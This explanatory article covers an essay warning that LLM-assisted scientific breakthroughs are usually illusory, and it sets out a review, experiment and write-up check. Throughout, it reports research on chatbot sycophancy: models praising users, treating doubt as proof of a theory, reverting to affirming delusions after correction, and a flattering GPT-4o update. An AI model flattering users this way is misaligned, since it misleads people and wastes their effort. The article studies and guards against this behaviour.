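# "Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real": eggsyntax's warning and how to check a claimed discovery

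## Why the post was written and whom it warns

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* is an advice essay by eggsyntax, a pseudonymous AI safety researcher, published on the web forum LessWrong on 2 September 2025. It is for people who have developed a theory or discovery in conversation with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and who believe the result is important new science. Eggsyntax argues that most of them are mistaken, largely because the chatbot agrees with them so readily. The essay lists signs that can help readers recognise whether they are in this situation, then gives a three-step check: a critical review by an LLM that has not seen the idea before, an experimental test, and a short public write-up.

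eggsyntax is no sceptic about AI in science. In the comments under the post eggsyntax mentions having led a team that found LLMs able to propose hypotheses and test them by experiment in invented toy domains.

### The submissions that prompted it

LessWrong hosts long essays on reasoning and, increasingly, on AI. Its moderators read every new user's first post or comment before it goes live. Since 2023 they have also published those they reject, usually with a reason, as they explained in *[New] Rejected Content Section*. This log gives outsiders an unusually good view of what people submit to the site.

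In July 2025 the moderator Raemon reported that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent" or "recursive" process they had discovered while talking to an LLM. Most of the writing looked AI-generated. The evidence was usually a conversation in which the user had prompted the chatbot into playing a newly self-aware AI. Raemon wanted a standard post that would talk these users out of their beliefs, and invited anyone to write it.

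The figure of 10 to 20 was an impression. A table by a colleague, RobertM, pointed to an average of about 8 a day in the previous month, and rising. Even this lower figure was a steep increase from an earlier average below 1. The table left out comments, which came to another 80 that month. Raemon found the lower number hard to reconcile with a morning queue of around 30 new users, most of whom the team seemed to reject for LLM-written text, but acknowledged that this count combined several kinds of user.

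Some of these posts may have reached LessWrong because chatbots recommended it. One reader spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots, some through anonymous sessions, where to post such material, and every time LessWrong was among the suggestions. The number of people affected across the internet therefore can't be estimated by scaling up the forum's intake. Another reader replied that it was unsurprising for a chatbot to suggest an AI forum for a conversation about AI, and that the alarming part was how many strangers turned up with the same confused story.

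Raemon had an answer by 11 July in *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (JustisMills, 2025). The essay was for people whose chatbot had named itself, thanked them for waking it and perhaps urged them to tell the world. A shorter part covered research done jointly with an LLM. eggsyntax thought the essay useful but felt it did not reach people with a scientific claim, and wrote the September post as a companion to it.

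The two kinds of submission overlap and are easy to confuse, but a person with a new theory of gravity need not believe anything unusual about the chatbot. They may regard it as just a clever tool, and will not recognise themselves in an essay about people who think ChatGPT has become conscious. Raemon's numbers mainly cover the awakening stories, so they are poor evidence of how many claimed breakthroughs were in circulation.

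### How a chatbot comes to agree with its user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users regardless of whether they are right. JustisMills traces it to the way companies build chatbots. They start with a system trained on a vast amount of writing to predict how a passage is likely to continue. To predict well, it has to pick up small clues about who is writing and what they want. This system makes a poor assistant on its own, because it may continue the words "chili recipe" with a recipe or with a menu of other recipes, as a web page would. Developers therefore add post-training, which gives the model one consistent character and trains it to produce replies that people rate highly. In mathematics and some factual subjects, they can reward correct answers instead. But there is no answer key for whether someone's new theory of consciousness is any good, so developers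 have to rely on people's approval.

This alone would not produce mystical or grandiose replies, since most people don't want them. But the model stays sensitive to context after post-training, and its replies shift with what the particular user appears to want. JustisMills says that if someone writes like a serious researcher on the edge of a great discovery, the model replies like the assistant in a film about that researcher's success. JustisMills doubts that this is deception, but the model's enthusiasm doesn't depend on the quality of the idea. Asking for brutal honesty doesn't fix this, because condemning every idea is as uninformative as praising every idea.

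Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train on ratings, makes a model more sycophantic. Developers first fit a reward r, a score that predicts which of two answers a human rater would prefer. Then they shift the model towards high-scoring answers. In the idealised case, training multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(βr), where β is how hard the developers push, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a user states something false, and let p be the probability that the model would have agreed before this training. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the correcting ones. The size of the change also scales with p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the model already has a firm answer.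 A model is unlikely to have a firm answer about a theory that is new, vague and written in home-made vocabulary, so claimed breakthroughs are probably among the cases where training can change its answer most.

The best-known failure of this sort came a few months before the post. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for free users of ChatGPT, and three days later it began a full withdrawal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the update as overly flattering or agreeable and attributed this to the company's focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the developers had, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been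 holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, the automated tests had looked good and the small group of users who tried the update had liked it, which is worrying because people are badly placed to report flattery aimed at them. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead.

However, human raters may deserve less blame than this account gives them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded the answers in three large collections of human preference judgments. Raters did favour the more agreeable answer, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the most common result in all three collections was a tie. Much of this preference occurred where the user was right and agreement was the proper response. The same researchers, who work at Meta,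 showed that AI judges that grade answers in place of people can also push models towards agreement. When they had a model write a grading rubric for the value "social harmony", the rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model on each of 20 such rubrics separately, and it agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, against 36.9% with rubrics for the opposite values. The effect is modest, and the team had picked values likely to produce it.

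A chatbot's agreement can build on itself over a long chat. The chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, which by the fiftieth message includes the user's hopes and a lot of earlier praise from the chatbot, so more praise is a natural continuation. eggsyntax refers readers to a *New York Times* report on a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which a user's false belief and the chatbot's affirmation strengthen each other.

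### The warning signs

eggsyntax's list opens with the circumstances of the verdict. An LLM has confirmed that the breakthrough is important, and it did so either in a discussion of more than 8 turns or with memory or personalisation switched on. Memory features extract snippets from a user's old chats and insert them into new ones, and *Recalling Too Well* (2026) gives evidence that they may increase sycophancy. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real users. They collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American students, about 90 queries each, and then had five models give personal advice with and without that material. A memory profile of the user raised overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

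The evidence on conversation length is weaker. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement in every model. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 (Claude 4.6 Opus) to 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini). A long stretch of unrelated technical questions and answers lowered inappropriate agreement slightly. The effect seems to depend on how much the conversation reveals about the user, and weeks of discussing one's own theory reveal a lot. The post gives no source for its threshold of 8 turns, which is best read as a rule of thumb. Many competent people have long chats with memory on, and people can also be fooled in short ones. One commenter reported being fooled perhaps twice a week while switching models often and keeping almost no history.

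The LLM has usually done part of the work too, such as writing code or putting the ideas into mathematical form. Equations used to be a rough signal that an author could do the math, but a chatbot can now write them for someone who can't check them. Many working scientists also use LLMs for these tasks, so this sign means little without the others.

The claimed breakthroughs are typically in physics, mathematics, AI, computer science, cryptography or consciousness, and often in several of these at once. Amateur theories of physics are much older than chatbots, and one reader, drawing on a video by the physicist Angela Collier, observed that amateur theories are most common in fields where a single discovery can make a person famous. Claims that combine fields are harder to check because few people know all of them well enough to spot an error. All of these fields also produce sound work,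 and some of that work combines them.

eggsyntax also asks whether the author has published peer-reviewed research in the area. Someone who hasn't is less likely to know what the field has already tried, and less likely to have colleagues who would point out the mistake over lunch. In that position a chatbot can become the only reviewer. But outsiders are sometimes right, and a publication record is no immunity: eggsyntax reminds readers of the many world-class scientists who ended up believing false things.

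These write-ups also share a vocabulary, which includes "recursive", "evolutionary", "fractal", "complexity", "quantum", "emergent", "coherence" and newly coined terms. Each of the established words has an exact technical meaning in some field but also works as a loose metaphor nearly anywhere, so a text can use it to connect distant subjects without claiming anything measurable. In rejected posts and on a Reddit forum for LLM-made physics, eggsyntax found people adding quantities in entirely different units, something like a level of meaning plus the number of seconds since the Big Bang. Raemon also picked out "emergent" and "recursive" in the awakening stories. Finding the same words across such different subjects suggests that they come more from the chatbots than from the subjects. A specialist in fractals will also use the word "fractal", so the test is whether the writer has a definition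 for it.

The most telling sign is what the chatbot has written about the user. It may have praised the user's brilliance, assured them that they are not crazy, or treated their doubts as proof that the idea is sound. Praise for the user is not evidence for the theory. Treating doubt as proof is worse, because doubt is the one reaction that might have ended the episode. It is also illogical, since if voicing doubt counts in the theory's favour, voicing none must count against it. A sycophantic model would flatter the author of a correct theory in the same words, so the flattery doesn't show that the theory is false, but it does make the chatbot's verdict worthless as evidence.

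Apart from the list, eggsyntax mentions people puzzled that experts do not answer their letters. Good and bad ideas alike would now go unanswered, because researchers receive more claimed breakthroughs than they can read.

The signs describe people who mistakenly believe they have made a breakthrough with an LLM's help. Nobody has measured how often the same signs appear in people whose ideas are sound, so there is no way to estimate from a match how likely an idea is to be wrong. eggsyntax concludes only that someone who matches several signs has an excellent reason to check.

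### The argument from base rates

The argument for checking rests on a base rate, the share of claims of a given kind that turn out to be true, so it would hold even without the list. Most new ideas in science are wrong, including those of trained scientists. Among people who believe they have made a breakthrough with an LLM, according to eggsyntax, far more have fooled themselves than have found something. Someone in that position should start from that base rate and ask what sets their own case apart.

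Feeling sure does not distinguish a real breakthrough from a false one. Nearly everyone who claims a breakthrough feels sure of it, and an idea whose flaw they can't find feels the same as an idea without one. Confidence would count as evidence only if people with real discoveries felt more of it than people with false ones, and there is little reason to expect that when a chatbot reassures both equally. One commenter recalled excitedly believing they had settled P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science. They had found a way to turn a hard problem into an easy one, and only later noticed that translating the easy solution back was as hard as the original problem.

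Chatbots have probably lowered the odds that a claimed breakthrough is real. eggsyntax's "wild guess" is that they have multiplied by ten the number of people who believe they have made one. If real discoveries by the same sort of people have not increased as much, a claim made with a chatbot's help now deserves less initial trust than an amateur theorist's claim did before chatbots.

These are all estimates. The post doesn't count how many breakthroughs were claimed or how many failed, and LessWrong's log is a skewed sample if chatbots direct people there. But the argument doesn't require much precision, because whether one such claim in fifty is real or one in ten thousand, a quick check takes almost no time compared with months of further work on a mistake.

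A base rate cannot settle an individual case, and eggsyntax does not use it that way. When people on Twitter and Reddit responded to the post by mocking the whole idea of using LLMs in science, eggsyntax added a note telling them they were wrong, because an idea's validity depends on its content and its fit with the world, not on how its author came by it. On this view, checking a real breakthrough does it no harm, though this is true only to the extent that the check can tell good ideas from bad ones.

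## Step 1: asking a fresh model for a critical review

If readers do only one part of the check, eggsyntax asks them to do this one, which takes a few minutes. They give a written account of their idea to a fresh model, an LLM with no earlier conversation, memory or personal settings connected to the idea or its author, and ask it for a critical review. This is meant to keep the new model from getting clues about what the user hopes to hear, which the first chatbot may have had weeks to pick up.

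### The procedure

In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, eggsyntax recommends GPT-5 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.1 or both, provided the user has never discussed the idea with them. That advice dates from September 2025, and companies have released stronger models since, so someone doing the check now should use a current one.

A new account is best. Otherwise, the user should turn off all memory, personalisation and custom instructions, since Jain and colleagues found that a memory profile made some models markedly more agreeable. A temporary chat may not be enough, as one reader who tried the prompt in one on ChatGPT noticed that it could still access the account's saved memory.

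Users should also decide how much weight to give the answer before they see it. A commenter thought it would be better to engage with the model's arguments instead. eggsyntax replied that people who have been fooled already have plenty of feedback on the details but lack an overall judgement, and that without some commitment they will find it easy to dismiss a verdict they don't like. The commitment has to apply to both outcomes, so anyone who would count approval in the idea's favour must also count criticism against it. The commenter still has a point, because a model can misunderstand complicated work. If the review identifies a specific error, the user can check it, whatever weight they gave the overall verdict.

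Next, the user attaches a document with the key information and any evidence. eggsyntax doesn't explain why it should be a document, but one advantage is that it can present the idea without the conversation that produced it. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) placed models inside existing delusional chats. The models did better than the original chatbots had, but still showed some of the same behaviour. Pasting in the old transcript would probably lead the fresh model to show some of it too.

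The prompt begins with a request for a careful critical analysis from a scientific perspective, starting with a 200-word summary. The summary is useful whatever the verdict, because if it describes some other idea, either the model has misread the document or the document is unclear. The user then asks:

- how far the project is scientifically valid;
- how far it is new;
- whether it is science, art or something else, and why;
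- whether the mathematics is correct throughout;
- whether it is one of the many interesting research projects that people carry out with LLMs, or a case of someone fooled into believing they are doing such research.

Mentioning both possibilities in the last question gives the model less of a hint about which answer the user wants. The prompt also includes instructions to recheck conclusions, consider several hypotheses about the project throughout, and assign each a probability at every step. Presumably this makes it harder for the model to settle on one explanation early and then argue for it.

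The user doesn't say whose work it is. eggsyntax warns that models often respond with validation when users present work as their own. Ending the review with an email to the author also helps, since it treats the author as someone other than the user. One commenter uses a similar trick to get feedback on grant applications, telling the model that they are involved in the grant process without mentioning that they are the applicant.

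eggsyntax strongly advises against showing a critical review to the chatbot that helped develop the idea, though the user will be tempted to. If that chatbot has already misled the user, it will probably do so again by generating reasons why the critic is wrong. Asking the new model how to fix the problems it found is safer, but its answers can also become flattering over a long discussion, once the user's messages have shown what they want to hear.

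### What happens to criticism in a long conversation

eggsyntax offered no experiment in support of this warning. More than a year later, Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, found much the same pattern in simulated conversations. Luthra adapted the simulated users from Tim Hua's *AI induced psychosis*, in which the model Grok-4 played nine people with increasingly severe symptoms. One of them began with curiosity about prime numbers, went on to a "prime framework" that explained everything, and finally sold a house to fund a YouTube channel.

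Luthra tested Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen to examine six possible reasons why a model affirms delusional claims: it is just trying to help, it takes the user for an expert, emotional content confuses it, it treats humans differently from AI agents, it can't criticise the claims, or it doesn't recognise the role its own messages play.

The model was able to criticise the claims it had affirmed in conversation, and did so correctly when Luthra presented them on their own. Luthra also tried to correct the models partway through a chat by telling them at the fourth turn to be honest, telling them that their engagement had made the user more confident, or having them assess themselves. Each method produced explicit pushback, but after the simulated user resumed the original line, the models were affirming it again within a few turns. Neither stating the user's seniority nor removing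 the emotional content had a clear effect.

Luthra favors the explanation that a model builds on its own earlier validating messages and a short correction can't outweigh them, though the experiments didn't test this. In *Lost in Delusion*, a larger study consistent with this explanation, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) ran 4,200 simulated conversations with six models and found that failures correlated with how far a model had already accepted the user's premises.

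Luthra ran most of the interventions on Haiku 5.5 alone, and some of the samples were small. The claims were also delusional, so they were probably easier to criticise than a technical theory with one bad step. So the experiments support using a fresh model and keeping the exchange short, but they don't show that a fresh model will catch a subtle mistake.

The amount of drift also depends heavily on the model. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which researchers repeatedly put the same false statement to seven models in a single chat. The share of replies that agreed with it ranged from 0.08% for the most resistant model to 12.3% for the least resistant, and some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. One of the false statements was about a square with five sides. Models can judge such a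 claim much more reliably than a newly invented theory, so these rates may understate the problem for claimed breakthroughs.

### What the prompt returned when people tried it

eggsyntax first tried the prompt on one real case, from a person who had got in touch about a breakthrough. A reader then suggested using LessWrong's rejected posts. eggsyntax picked three, quickly, by rejection tag, title and length, and quoted verdicts from two models on each.

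GPT-5 Thinking rated one post's validity as low, though possibly salvageable as a toy model with substantial work. Gemini 2.5 Pro called the same post's mathematical foundation "critically flawed". Claude Opus 4.1 rated the validity of a post about consciousness as low to moderate, Gemini rated it as low, and both placed the post nearer to philosophy of mind than to science. The reviews were more favorable for a jargon-heavy plan to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. GPT-5 Thinking called the plan measured and warned that self-deception could creep in through the choice of metrics. Claude accepted the individual components but found no argument that combining them would produce AGI. eggsyntax thought these results fairly reasonable and was glad that the models hadn't completely rejected the AGI plan, because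 it was hard to evaluate but not obvious nonsense.

But human moderators had already rejected all three posts, so a model that gave everything a negative review would have done just as well on them. To find out whether the prompt can tell good work from bad, someone would also have to run it on sound work that the model had never seen.

Another reader supplied a harder case, a draft essay on ageing that the reader described as "crank-flavored". The essay presented ageing as a side effect of the body's defences against cancer, so that in a sense ageing extends life. The reader added a request for online searches to the prompt and ran it on three models.

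| Model | Validity | Novelty | Overall description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Valid "to a very large extent" | Limited | High-quality science communication |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Moderate to high, if the author corrects some overreaching claims | Moderate | Theoretical essay |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 7/10 | 2/10 | Popular science essay |

Gemini praised the essay lavishly, calling it "masterful" and comparing it to the work of well-known science writers. GPT-5 Thinking spent five minutes on its review and searched the web several times. It gave the probabilities the prompt requests, but these were for theories of ageing (for example, 0.55 that defence against cancer is a major driver) and didn't address whether the author was fooling themselves. Claude mentioned naked mole rats, which resist cancer and live exceptionally long, and pointed out that biologists have studied this trade-off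 for decades. The reader thought Claude came closest to their own view of the essay.

The three reviews differ more in tone than in substance. Even Gemini wrote that the essay contained no new data and no new testable hypothesis, though an author hoping for a breakthrough would have had to read past a lot of praise to find that. eggsyntax hadn't seen the essay and said it was hard to judge the reviews without it.

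A third reader used a text of about 200 kilobytes that was machine-written from the start. The reader had asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for something "compelling, visionary" based on several essays about minds and AI, then had models revise it repeatedly, finishing with GPT-5 Pro, and never read the final version. GPT-5 Pro ranked it above several well-known essays. The reader did get the text classified as the work of a crank with another, much blunter prompt, which told the model that its job was to filter out spam from cranks. This suggests that eggsyntax's prompt had not done so. But the blunt prompt gives away the expected answer, and the reader didn't report trying it on a good text. eggsyntax asked for the file to use as a test case for future versions.

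An earlier version of the post also recommended Gemini 2.5 Pro. eggsyntax dropped it after trying the prompt on more cases, because Gemini was too prone to sycophancy even with the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also sycophantic in Hua's simulations, where it told a user that their idea was "a Copernican-level shift in perspective for the field of AI safety". In a later test with a simulated delusional user, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model did not, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. Both tests used conversations rather than document reviews, and later Gemini models may behave differently.

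### Whether a model can tell good ideas from bad

One commenter called the whole check, and Step 1 in particular, "pretty useless", arguing that current models can't tell good ideas from bad. The commenter had expected the prompt's wording to push models towards negative verdicts, but saw from other comments that their reviews were still flattering. The commenter added that on obscure topics, a model that lacks the answer treats the prompt's claims as correct.

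JustisMills had been nearly as pessimistic two months earlier in *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, estimating that an LLM will call anything more coherent than a 3 out of 10 "good". JustisMills did not think asking it to be harsh would fix this, and also thought that LLMs know the basics of almost every field but become unreliable near the frontier of knowledge, where any real breakthrough would be.

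Newer models may have moved towards the opposite fault. Horn (2026) complained in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models* that recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic constantly add small caveats and disagreements that have little to do with whether a claim is true. This is one user's impression, but if it is right, mild criticism from these models is weaker evidence of a real problem than it was from older ones.

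eggsyntax conceded a good deal to the critics. The prompt was the best that eggsyntax could come up with in the time available, and anyone with a better one was welcome to replace it. Its purpose was also narrow, to help people notice when their work doesn't qualify as science under any reasonable definition. When another commenter worried about discouraging unconventional but valuable work, eggsyntax answered that in their experience models given this prompt still do their best to give projects the benefit of the doubt. This is some comfort to people with good ideas, but the same leniency lets weak ideas through. The post itself tells readers whose ideas fail the check that LLMs "can't be trusted to objectively evaluate your ideas". That fits with Step 1 only if the review is a coarse filter for the worst cases.

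The question about novelty is easier to fix. A commenter suggested asking the model to search for earlier work on the idea, since models readily call something new but tend not to report that a long search found nothing. An outsider can check the results by opening the links. Searching worked for the ageing essay, when another reader who vaguely remembered hearing a similar idea at conferences looked for it and found an article on the subject.

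### How much a verdict is worth

An invented example shows how much a favourable review should change someone's mind. Suppose people bring 10,000 claimed breakthroughs to a reviewer, and 20 of them are real. The reviewer approves 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones. That makes 18 real claims and 1,996 false ones, so about 0.9% of the approved claims are real. If the same reviewer approved only 2% of the false claims, the figure would rise to about 8%.

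| False claims approved | Real claims among those approved | Real claims among those criticised |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 of 9,000 (0.2%) | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) |
| 20% | 18 of 2,014 (0.9%) | 2 of 7,986 (0.03%) |
| 2% | 18 of 218 (8%) | 2 of 9,782 (0.02%) |

The strength of an approval as evidence depends on the ratio between the reviewer's approval rates for real and false claims. Before the review, the odds that a claim is real are 1 to 499. Approval multiplies them by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which gives about 1 to 111. A reviewer who approves 90% of all claims, real or false, has a ratio of 1, so approval leaves the odds unchanged. The same is true of a reviewer who rejects 99% of all claims. For an approved claim to be as likely real as not, the ratio would have to be 499, so a reviewer who approves 90% of real claims could approve only about one false claim in 550. The few tests of eggsyntax's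 prompt are far too small to show what its real rates are, but the results for the ageing essay and the machine-written text give no reason to expect anything so strict.

If a second reviewer were as good as the 20% reviewer and its mistakes were unrelated, approval from both would raise the figure to about 4%. But companies train their models on similar text with similar methods, so two models will often wrongly approve the same document, and the second approval adds less evidence than an independent one would.

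Repeating the review until it comes out well makes a favourable result less reliable. If each attempt gives a false idea an independent 20% chance of approval, an author who tries up to five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one favourable review. An approval obtained this way is almost no evidence that the idea is correct. Users should therefore decide in advance how many reviews to request and how much weight to give them.

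Approval therefore justifies only the effort of a real test. Criticism can lead the author to drop an idea within minutes, before spending more months on it or writing to strangers about it. In the example, the reviewer wrongly rejects two real discoveries out of 20, but their authors can still recover them by fixing the specific faults the reviewer found or showing that those faults aren't there.

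## Steps 2 and 3: testing the idea, making it public, and how readers responded

Step 2 is an experiment. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, eggsyntax says this step takes more work than the review in Step 1 and is even more important. The person with the idea has to state a specific, testable, quantitative hypothesis, design an experiment that could falsify it, preregister the prediction and analysis, then run the experiment and evaluate the results.

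### Step 2: turning an idea into a prediction

The hypothesis should ideally fit into a couple of sentences. In the comments, eggsyntax recalls computer scientist Tony Hoare's remark that a programmer can make a program so simple that it obviously has no errors, or so complicated that it has no obvious errors. eggsyntax thinks something similar happens with theories. A long document full of new terms may seem free of mistakes only because nobody can follow it.

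Suppose someone has concluded, with a chatbot's help, that attention is "a coherence field that resonates with the body's rhythms". No observation would count against this claim as stated. If a friend asks what would be different if it were false, the claim's author might predict that people memorising a list of 30 words will recall at least two more words when they hear a pulse at their own resting heart rate than when the pulse is 20% faster.

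The author could recruit 100 volunteers and have each learn one list with each pulse, in random order. Comparing the heart-rate pulse with silence would be a weaker test, because a more ordinary theory, that any steady beat helps people concentrate, also predicts that the pulse will do better. eggsyntax tells readers to test predictions that other theories don't make.

Next, the author preregisters the study by recording the number of volunteers, the predicted difference and the analysis on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a free website where researchers store plans and data. eggsyntax recommends the simplest analysis that is likely to work. Here the author can calculate the difference between each volunteer's two scores and average these differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of about 5 words, 100 volunteers will be enough to estimate the average to within about one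 word either way (2 × 5/√100 = 1). If the choice of pulse makes no difference, the plausible range will probably run from about −1 to +1, well short of the predicted 2, and the hypothesis will have failed.

Without a preregistered plan, the author could rescue the theory by looking at reaction times, then at only the women, then at only the people who slept well. With 20 unrelated measures and the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance of finding at least one "significant" effect where none exists is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Lampa (2026), in *We need more science in the judgment of AI*, warned that people who don't fix their criteria before a test tend to adapt their expectations to the result. The warning was about people carried away by impressive AI demonstrations, but an author who has spent months on a theory has even more reason to do this. Lampa also thought that looking around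 for something interesting is a good way to find hypotheses, as long as nobody mistakes it for a test.

The theory in the example could also turn out to be untestable. Suppose the experiment fails and the author explains that the volunteers' fields were not coherent that day. If the only way to tell whether a field is coherent is to see whether the pulse worked, the theory allows every possible result and predicts nothing. The ideas eggsyntax has read often have this problem, because they are described too vaguely to imply any concrete claim about the world.

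A success would also have limits, since it would support a small claim about pulses and memory but provide hardly any evidence on whether attention is a field. eggsyntax advises people who can't afford an experiment to shrink the hypothesis until they can test it, but also warns against experiments that couldn't falsify the theory's key claims. The grander the theory, the harder it is to follow both pieces of advice. eggsyntax acknowledges that this step condenses into one paragraph a skill that people often spend years learning, and suggests running further experiments to test other ways the hypothesis could be false.

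In some fields, an idea is easy to test. One commenter couldn't see how anyone could believe they had made a major breakthrough in computer science without running an algorithm that did something impressive. Someone who thinks they have a faster way to sort a list can time it. But a chatbot may have written both the program and the timing code, so a spectacular result may be a bug. Another commenter, whose organisation Coordinal builds AI agents for research, tells those agents to assume that any surprising result is a bug and to debug until they find it. That is good advice for people too, though the commenter admitted that the instruction alone isn't enough.

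### Pure mathematics and proof assistants

eggsyntax exempts pure mathematics from Step 2. A theorem makes no prediction about an experiment, and in a footnote eggsyntax says only that mathematicians probably need feedback from somewhere else and that they aren't qualified to suggest where. This is a large gap, since mathematics is one of the fields where the post says claimed breakthroughs are most common.

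A proof assistant can now do much of the work of checking a mathematical proof. In Lean, the author writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found or how much its author hopes it is right, so it avoids the sycophancy that makes an LLM's approval hard to interpret. An amateur who can't write Lean can ask an LLM to translate the argument. If the argument has a gap, the translation will usually fail at that step.

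Lean certifies the formal statement, which may not be the statement the author had in mind. The Goldbach conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the LLM's file includes its own definition of "prime" and the definition mistakenly covers every odd number, the theorem is trivial, because any even number n is 1 plus n − 1, and both of those are odd. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but it would show nothing about primes. Other mistakes have the same effect, such as an assumption that no number satisfies, because a theorem that depends on it applies to no numbers. Lean also lets users leave gaps in a proof, with a warning, and add their own axioms. Outsiders can easily check for both with a built-in command that lists the axioms a proof relies on, but checking the definitions takes someone who understands the subject.

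The software also doesn't show whether a theorem matters. According to the notes on recent papers in *llm research*, the mathematician Terence Tao argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that a huge number of AI-assisted proofs that nobody reads or understands would solve many problems without benefiting the mathematical community. The exemption covers only pure mathematics. Someone who proves in Lean that their equations for gravity are consistent still needs Step 2 to find out whether those equations correctly describe gravity.

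### Step 3: making the result public

In eggsyntax's view, an idea that has survived both steps still has a pretty good chance of being wrong. The invented example from Step 1, in which a favourable review left the odds that a claim was real at about 1 to 111, can illustrate why. Suppose an experiment comes out positive for 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. A positive result multiplies the odds by 16, to about 1 to 7, or a chance of roughly 13%. A second positive result would raise the chance to about 70%, but only if the second experiment didn't share the faults of the first. Other people are much more likely than the author to design an experiment without those faults, which is a good reason to go public.

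eggsyntax asks for the clearest, shortest and simplest write-up the author can manage. It should contain:

- the hypothesis;
- a link to the LLM review from Step 1, with an invitation to repeat it;
- a brief account of the tests the idea passed;
- links to the preregistration, the raw data and the analysis;
- one sentence on why the result is interesting and important.

The author should ask politely for feedback and avoid self-praise, because scientists take a claim less seriously the longer its author insists on its importance. If nobody responds, eggsyntax recommends making the text even clearer and shorter, then trying again.

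A summary can also be too brief. An early version of the post had a footnote with a letter, written by GPT-5, that introduced Einstein's special relativity to a sceptical reader. A commenter found it worse than useless. The letter left out the equations, with an offer to supply them on request, so someone with a false theory could have written it just as easily. It also presented as new several principles that, according to the commenter, physicists before Einstein already knew in exact form. The commenter said that if a student who had rediscovered their published work emailed them a correct formal derivation, they would try to include the student in future research, but a vague summary of the same work would be much less exciting. eggsyntax dropped the footnote. The short version therefore has to keep whatever would be hard to produce if the idea were wrong, which in most cases means the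 numbers.

The post gives little advice on whom to send the write-up to. 4 gravitons' *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong* (2026) addresses this question from the perspective of someone who receives such write-ups. The blogger, a former physicist who is now a science journalist, had written for Anthropic about AI tackling a publishable physics problem, and readers began sending in their own discoveries. The blogger replies that scientists specialise so narrowly that only a few people can evaluate any given idea. Those people write the papers on it, so anyone who reads the papers knows their names. Writing to the wrong person suggests that the author doesn't read those papers and can't tell whether the idea makes sense. Going to a journalist first doesn't help either, because the journalist has to find an independent expert who will speak well of the result.

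This is generally fair, but it disadvantages ideas that combine several fields, for which there may be no obvious list of people. One of eggsyntax's commenters thought authors should approach the right community much earlier, after less preparation. They suggested sending a polite email that shows one or two small results and asks what to do next, in the hope of writing a paper together. The commenter saw being right and being accepted as separate problems and thought the post confused them. But earlier emails from people who have been fooled would add to the volume that already keeps scientists from answering.

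### If the idea fails

eggsyntax expects many readers to find out that their idea is wrong, and warns that this can be a serious emotional blow after so much time and effort. They should be gentle with themselves and remember how many smart people have fallen into the same trap. eggsyntax does not want them to give up on intellectual work. The practical lesson is to look for a falsifiable hypothesis sooner next time and try to knock it down before building anything on it. Speculation is still welcome, since every theory needs a stage at which its author is only playing with it, so long as they know which stage they are in.

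The blogger 4 gravitons is blunter, arguing that someone who wants to produce a paper without wanting to read any probably cares more about sounding important than about the subject. The blogger suggests that they would do better to use AI on a topic whose technical literature they enjoy. The blogger speaks from experience, having left physics after years of telling themselves that not enjoying papers and talks was just part of the job.

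### Does science need a hypothesis and an experiment?

Step 2 drew the most substantial criticism. Charlie Steiner, a LessWrong commenter, called it the weakest part of the essay, both as philosophy of science and as a way of talking to its intended readers. The post introduces the four parts as what ideas need "to qualify as science", and Steiner gave counterexamples to each. He argued that scientists also make observational studies, fit curves to data and build instruments, all without a hypothesis. A hypothesis need not be quantitative, because guessing the right causal structure can be important without any numbers. It also need not be testable against the current theory, since finding a simpler way to make the same predictions is still science. Some researchers explain existing results, while others work out a prediction and leave the experiment to someone else. Steiner considered public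 preregistration virtuous but optional.

Steiner also thought that readers who believed they had a breakthrough might feel that eggsyntax had set unrealistic standards just to win the argument. Steiner still found the steps useful, because they let an outsider convince scientists without much work on the scientists' part, and because many who scoffed at an underdog theory would take notice if it passed such a test.

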